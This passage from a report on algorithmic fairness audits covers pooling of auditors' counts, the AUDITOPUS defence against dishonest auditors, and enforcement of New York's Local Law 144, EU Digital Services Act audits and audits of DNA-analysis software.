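Sharing afterwards kept reducing the error as more auditors joined, up to five, the most the researchers tried. Joint planning with equal numbers helped up to about four auditors, but adding a fifth either reduced the error only slightly or increased it. The increase was clearest in the insurance data, where two of the five attributes split people very unevenly, at about 85 to 15 and 82 to 18.

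These tests show that the theory works on realistic populations. But the researchers assumed that one auditor controlled all the others and that everyone chose queries in the same way, so the tests do not show how well separate organisations would cooperate.

De Vos and colleagues also state that a system respects demographic parity under the Digital Services Act if the gap is no more than 0.2, citing the European Commission's 2020 proposal for the law. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, contains neither this tolerance nor a demographic parity test in its articles on risk assessments and audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to perform these audits, defines a "materiality threshold" but does not give it a number. Under the regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks that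 the platform itself uses.

The 0.2 may come from confusion with the four-fifths rule. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) writes that rule as a ratio of at least 1 − ε, with ε equal to 20%, and uses the same symbol for the permitted difference in demographic parity. A permitted difference of 0.2 is a much weaker test, because a tool that selected 20% of men and 2% of women would pass it. The mistake does not affect the paper's results on accuracy, which do not depend on any pass mark.

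### Sum the counts instead of averaging the gaps

Organisations that cannot share their queries, perhaps because these contain medical records or job applications, can share totals. It matters which totals they share. Suppose two auditors test the same hiring tool with applications from different employers:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.30 |
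| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | −0.10 |
| Both | 46 of 100 (46%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.26 |

The average of the two auditors' gaps is 0.10, but the gap in their combined data is 0.26. The average is lower because it gives auditor 2's ten applications from group A as much weight as auditor 1's 90. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) recommend that each auditor share the number of queries and the number of positive decisions for each group. Adding these counts across auditors gives exactly the result one auditor would get from all the queries.

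One auditor's estimate of a gap can be almost useless when auditors hold very different data. In one of the researchers' simulations, 20 honest auditors tested the same system, and the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2. Many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

Summing can itself reverse a result, a danger well known in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, re-examined trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found that its apparent effect on heart attacks reversed when they pooled all the trials' patients. They also found reversals in nine of 157 other collections of trials, though none was statistically significant. Such reversals can occur when the groups being compared differ in size from one trial to the next, as groups A and B do in the hiring example.

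If 90% of group A's real applicants apply to the first employer and 90% of group B's to the second, the tool selects 46% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap of 0.26 is correct. But if each group divides its applications equally between the employers, the true rates are 30% and 20%, and the gap is 0.10. In that case, the auditors should weight each employer's selection rate for a group by the share of that group that applies there.

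Biswas and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations even when every auditor was honest. When auditors with few queries reused them to keep up with auditors who had many, the reused queries had too much influence. For one system, the pooled estimate of the gap was 0.157, while the true gap was 0.228. When auditors used each query only once, the final estimate was exactly right.

### When a member of the group lies

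An auditor who sees only another auditor's totals cannot tell whether they are genuine. Biswas and colleagues show that a few dishonest auditors can change the verdict. In their example, 20 honest auditors tested whether a language model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic more often than comments about Christians. The true gap was 0.23, and the criterion allowed 0.05. Two dishonest auditors then joined, and each reported a large invented batch of comments about Muslims, none of them flagged as toxic. This was enough to make the model pass. With a third dishonest auditor, the model appeared to flag comments about Christians more often.

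A common defence against false data is to ignore extreme values, for instance by using the median. But an honest auditor with an unusual set of queries may also report an extreme value. Ignoring that value discards evidence about people the other auditors missed.

The researchers' alternative, AUDITOPUS, compares each member with their own earlier reports instead of with the other members. It works as follows:

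1. In each round, every auditor sends the system a fixed number of new queries, 300 in the main tests, drawn at random from a private collection.
2. The auditor adds the results to four running totals, signs them and sends them to a few other members, who pass them on.
3. Each member checks three things in every new batch: the share of queries about group A, and the rate of positive decisions in each group.
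4. The member measures how far each differs from what the sender's earlier reports would predict.
5. The member gives suspicious batches less weight, adds up the weighted counts and calculates the gap.

The difference in step 4 is a number of standard deviations:

z = (s − kp) / √(kp(1 − p))

Here k is the number of queries in question, p is the rate in the sender's earlier reports, and s is the new count. The largest of the three differences, ignoring its sign and capped at 8, is the suspicion score S. The batch then receives this weight:

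Weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose a member has reported positive decisions for half of group A, and now reports them for all 150 new queries about that group. The difference is about 12 standard deviations, so S is 8 and the weight is 1/81, which means the batch of 300 queries counts as fewer than four. This catches dishonest members who keep changing their reports to cancel out the honest results. A member's first batch always receives full weight because there are no earlier reports to compare it with.

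The researchers tested AUDITOPUS on two language models, one that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and one that flagged toxic comments. For each model, they chose three comparisons between groups, all with a true gap above 0.05. Between 1 and 19 dishonest members joined 20 honest ones.

| Method | Average error, occupations | Unfair model passed | Average error, toxicity | Unfair model passed |
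|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum all the counts | 0.158 | 97% | 0.156 | 97% |
| Median | 0.135 | 24% | 0.180 | 48% |
| Average without the top and bottom 20% | 0.090 | 41% | 0.171 | 59% |
| AUDITOPUS | 0.034 | 3% | 0.034 | 26% |

AUDITOPUS's average error was at least 62% lower than that of either of the other defences. In the four comparisons with larger gaps, it never let the model pass, even when 19 of the 39 members were lying.

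AUDITOPUS did much worse when the true gap was close to the limit. All of its failures on toxicity came from a comparison of comments about Black and white people, where the gap was 0.060. It passed the model in 78% of the runs with dishonest members and in half the runs without them. An auditor would do better to call such a result inconclusive than to pass or fail the model.

### What AUDITOPUS takes for granted

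The method depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody approves every member, so a dishonest one cannot join under several names.
- Dishonest members may work with the company, but they do not cooperate with each other.
- The company answers the auditors as it answers everyone else, so there is no fairwashing on its side.
- The honest members' queries together represent the people the system judges.

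The second assumption favours the auditors, because a company that could recruit one dishonest member could probably recruit several and coordinate them. Those members could then divide the false results among themselves so that none of them had to make a suspicious change.

Even a single dishonest member might escape down-weighting by inventing a set of counts at the start and repeating it. The researchers tested only members who adjust their false counts in every round. A member who repeated the same counts would soon look almost perfectly consistent, and the formula would give its batches nearly full weight. Honest results vary by chance, so an honest batch would keep only about a fifth of its weight on average, and an honest auditor would have less influence than the dishonest one.

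Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade this type of check, but argue that such attackers can no longer respond to the honest results. That loss may matter little if the company already knows the true gap and can tell its accomplice what to report. It would be useful to add a backcheck, in which someone all the members trust inspects a random sample of each member's queries and sends them to the system again.

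### Audits that need more than a larger sample

Pooling works when the auditors want to estimate a number, but many audits have a different aim. Under the DSA, for example, auditors check whether a platform has taken "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. According to the European Commission, they should examine how minors use the service, whether any age checks work and how the platform monitors them. Several organisations may share this work, and the audit report must state which one was responsible for each part. They could pool their tests of the age checks to estimate an error rate, but they would still have to judge whether the measures were appropriate.

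A larger sample also cannot correct a mistake in the method. If five auditors use the same faulty program, pooling their results makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error. Somebody has to repeat the work independently. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) did this with earlier sock-puppet studies. It took about nine months of one person's work, partly because the code for one study was incomplete and the code for another was no longer available.

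The earlier studies had found that following a creator affected TikTok's recommendations most, but in the new audit, how long an account watched a video had the strongest influence. Mosnar and colleagues could not attribute the change to TikTok alone, because they had found flaws in the earlier methods. In some cases, the simulated users had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos.

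The new audit had a similar weakness. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, though the viewing history was almost complete. TikTok may therefore have ignored those actions when it chose videos. Pooling the old and new results would have hidden both problems.

Auditors who plan to pool their results can first analyse them separately, preferably with different methods, and look for disagreements. This check is weak when each audit is small. If two auditors each have a standard error of 0.10, their estimates must differ by about 0.28 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

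## Whether audits change what companies do

Auditors who pool their queries can measure more precisely how unfair a hiring tool is, but the employer may go on using it regardless. In their 2024 review of audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, Birhane and colleagues found that only some led to accountability. For a finding to count, at least one of these things has to follow:

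- publication, so that customers, job applicants and journalists can put pressure on the company
- a duty to respond, so that the company has to say what it will change or why it refuses
- action by a regulator or court that can impose a penalty or stop the system
- redress for people the system has already harmed, such as compensation or a fresh decision

### Companies named in a public audit

The best-known evidence that publicity changes what companies do comes from *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of face-analysis software. It named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, whose products misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Several months later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

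At the three named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%.

The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew how the auditors had tested them and may have improved most on that test. Fixing the fault made their products better, so they had a commercial reason to do it, whereas a company may be slower to fix a fault that earns it money.

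### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City tried to make publicity routine. The council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer in the city that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion has three duties:

1. It must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results each year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
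2. It must publish a summary of the audit on its website.
3. It must tell candidates that it will use the tool.

Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio. The duties fall on the employer, although another company usually built the tool and holds much of the data.

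The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, the law may therefore require an audit from only one of them. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

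The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. It relies mainly on complaints. Job applicants cannot sue under this law but can sue under other discrimination laws.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to candidates. The search was done in autumn 2023 by 155 Cornell University students, who acted as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

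The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them involve a violation.

| Why a student might find nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
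| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it secret to reduce legal risk | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because publication has to be "clear and conspicuous" |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a violation rate because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

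One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. This is a change in conduct, but it may not have made hiring fairer, since the people who replaced the tools may be biased too.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But people in the audit industry told another research team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several audit firms also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

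Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. A single violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500 in penalties, while a published impact ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. A law could protect employers from being sued over the results they publish, but that would take useful evidence away from people the audited tool had harmed.

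### What auditors saw

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked under the law during its first months. Most liked its aims but thought it was ineffective. Several blamed lobbying by employers and software companies for the law's narrow definition of which tools it covers.

Auditors often struggled to get data because employers hired them, but software companies held the records and had little reason to cooperate. Nondisclosure agreements between some employers and software companies blocked access altogether. The rules also gave little guidance on which records to use, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

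Missing information about applicants led to some poor substitutes. The rules forbid auditors to guess people's race or sex, but some guessed from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the US population is.

Interviewees also disagreed about who could be an auditor. Some thought an auditor should never advise the client on repairs, while others sold advice alongside the audit. In a few early cases, another department of the same organisation did the audit, on the grounds that this made it independent.

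Some auditors did see changes inside companies. One described clients who first insisted the data must be wrong, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. The same auditor said the audit gave staff a single document about the system and a way to discuss it. Another said such a document helped staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. These accounts come from people who sell auditing services, and none of them measured whether hiring became fairer.

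### What the published audits contain

The tools look worse in a larger collection of audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.80.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each, so one low ratio in every report would make only about 3% of the ratios low. The later collection also covers more employers and another year.

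In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

s / (a + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Here a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 54/250 to 104/250. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.30 gives a ratio between 0.72 and 1.39, so the tool might fail the four-fifths rule.

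On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure falls to 28% if the applicants whose race or sex is unknown were divided among the groups in the same way as everyone else. This second assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who do.

Other problems came from methods that the law allows:

- *Pooled data:* an auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. A reader often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.
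- *Test data:* if there are too few real records, the auditor can use invented ones. One audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, which would say nothing about how the tool treats real people.
- *The median:* if a tool scores people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33.

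The collection also cannot show whether the tools became fairer. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. The reports seldom gave the tool's version number, so a better ratio might reflect a change in either the tool or the applicants. Some organisations posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

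### Seventeen problems where the city found one

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, in which the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

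The city department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

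The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Another of the Comptroller's audits suggests that such changes can take years. According to City & State (2026), the Comptroller followed up on 2023 recommendations about the city's own use of AI and found that the city had only partly carried them out by April 2026. The city had written definitions and set up a steering committee, but some risk assessments were still voluntary and agencies still reported their own tools.

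New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Two rounds of audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA goes further than Local Law 144 because platforms must respond to their auditors' recommendations and the European Commission can fine the platforms. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024, and a second round followed a year later.

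Almost every platform has failed some part of its Digital Services Act audit. In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026). In the second round, Stripchat received a positive overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and 19 platforms negative ones, according to KPMG's *2024 Digital Services Act (DSA) Audit Reports Benchmark*. Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

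The more detailed results behind those overall opinions improved. The table uses figures from the firm's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026). These figures appear to refer to individual obligations, since nearly all the overall opinions were negative.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

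Platforms may have fixed some of the problems, or they may have become better at documenting what they already did. Other possible explanations are that more platforms took part in the second round and that some returning platforms changed auditors. KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, also has an interest in showing that such audits work.

X is the clearest example of a platform that changed its auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), Albert, of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, writes that X hired another firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. The DSA limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but a platform can still replace a critical one after a year.

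Some of FTI's criticisms concerned obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so the audit cannot have prompted that investigation. It is unclear whether the Commission used FTI's findings when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. Albert questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. The Commission may also influence the audits, because KPMG says that the Commission's investigations continued to constrain auditors' overall conclusions.

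The Commission also has reasons to be careful with the reports. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers label paid promotions. The auditors passed all eight, but they interpreted the rule differently, and some tested compliance more rigorously than others. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that some platforms had set the benchmarks for their own compliance.

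The reports also arrive late. X's second audit report covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025), and the second round of audit reports appeared about five months after that period ended. A regulator that wants to stop a current harm needs newer evidence. It also needs political support, and *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes growing tension between the EU and American platforms over enforcement.

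### DNA evidence in court

An audit can have more immediate consequences in a criminal trial. Probabilistic genotyping software compares a mixed DNA sample from a crime scene with a suspect's profile. It calculates a likelihood ratio, for example how much more probable the sample is if it came from the suspect and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people. A laboratory has to audit the software before using it in real cases.

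The audit should establish which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range set by the laboratories' audits. The judges had a clear limit from the audits to apply, and the defendants had a hearing at which to raise it, whereas a rejected job applicant usually has no such limit to cite and no hearing.

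The audits that Jin and colleagues studied could meet the profession's standard without setting any such limit. Some also tested the software under easier conditions than a real case. The audits by the Palm Beach sheriff's office and the Maryland State Police gave the software the true number of people whose DNA was in a sample. In a real case, an analyst has to estimate that number, and a wrong estimate can make the result unreliable. In one audit by New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people.

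The standard allows this partly because it treats the analyst's input as separate from the software's performance. The New York laboratory also said a trained analyst would notice and correct some of the wrong results, but it did not test this.

A judge who sees that an audit complied with the standard may not learn any of this. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with professional standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A weak standard can therefore do harm by making a judge more willing to trust an inadequate audit.

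The study is limited because three of the five audits were older than the standard and only one claimed to comply with it. The researchers also read the standard's requirements as generously as they could, so a strict inspector might have failed some of the audits. The five reports were the only ones in the public collection, although 91 American laboratories use the software they covered.

### What went with a change in conduct

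The cases differ in who could act on the audit results and in how well anyone measured what happened next. The table also includes the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

| Audits | Who could act on a bad result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Customers and the press | Error rates fell at all three named companies |
| Local Law 144 | The city, but only if the audit or notice was missing or defective | One employer avoided the tools for jobs in the city; the effect on discrimination is unknown |
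| DSA | The Commission | Fewer negative conclusions, but X replaced a critical auditor |
| DNA software | Judges | Courts excluded some results |
| Pollution in Gujarat | A regulator that could cut off a plant's utilities | Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations |

In the three cases with the clearest changes, the auditor measured something specific, and someone with power over the auditee had a reason to care about it. *Gender Shades* prompted changes through publication alone, perhaps because it covered only three companies and its results were easy to understand. Under Local Law 144, each employer publishes its results on its own website, where even trained students struggled to find them.

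The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat. But the regulator there was already punishing heavy polluters, so the result suggests that truthful audits change conduct when a regulator is ready to act on them. It does not show that audits would change conduct under a law like New York's, which has no penalty for a biased tool.

None of the cases did much to help people already harmed. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. This was the first American settlement over bias in automated hiring. Local Law 144 would not have required an audit to check for this bias, because the law does not cover age.

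### How to test the effect of a penalty

A government would need a complete list of the tools in use before it could find out whether consequences matter. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a valid audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool. A register would show who had failed to file an audit, but only if the law defined covered tools by what they do rather than by how much weight employers say they give them.

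The agency could then randomly divide the employers whose tools had an impact ratio below 0.80 into two groups. One group would only have to publish the result, as employers in New York do now. The other would also have to submit a repair plan, undergo a second audit, and pay a fine if the tool still failed without a good reason.

The comparison group is essential because some bad results are due to chance. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.85, and an auditor tests it on 200 men and 200 women, with 30% of the men selected. The measured ratio has about a one-in-three chance of being below 0.80. If it is, the tool will probably pass the next audit even if nobody has changed anything, and without a comparison group the agency would mistake this for a repair.

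If 30% of employers would fix or abandon a failing tool after publication alone, and 50% would under threat of a fine, the study would need about 93 employers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organisations that had posted audits under Local Law 144, so the study would have to cover a larger jurisdiction or a broader law.

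The second audit should also follow applicants through to a job offer. Otherwise an employer could adjust the tool to select more women, reject them at the interview, and appear to have solved the problem.
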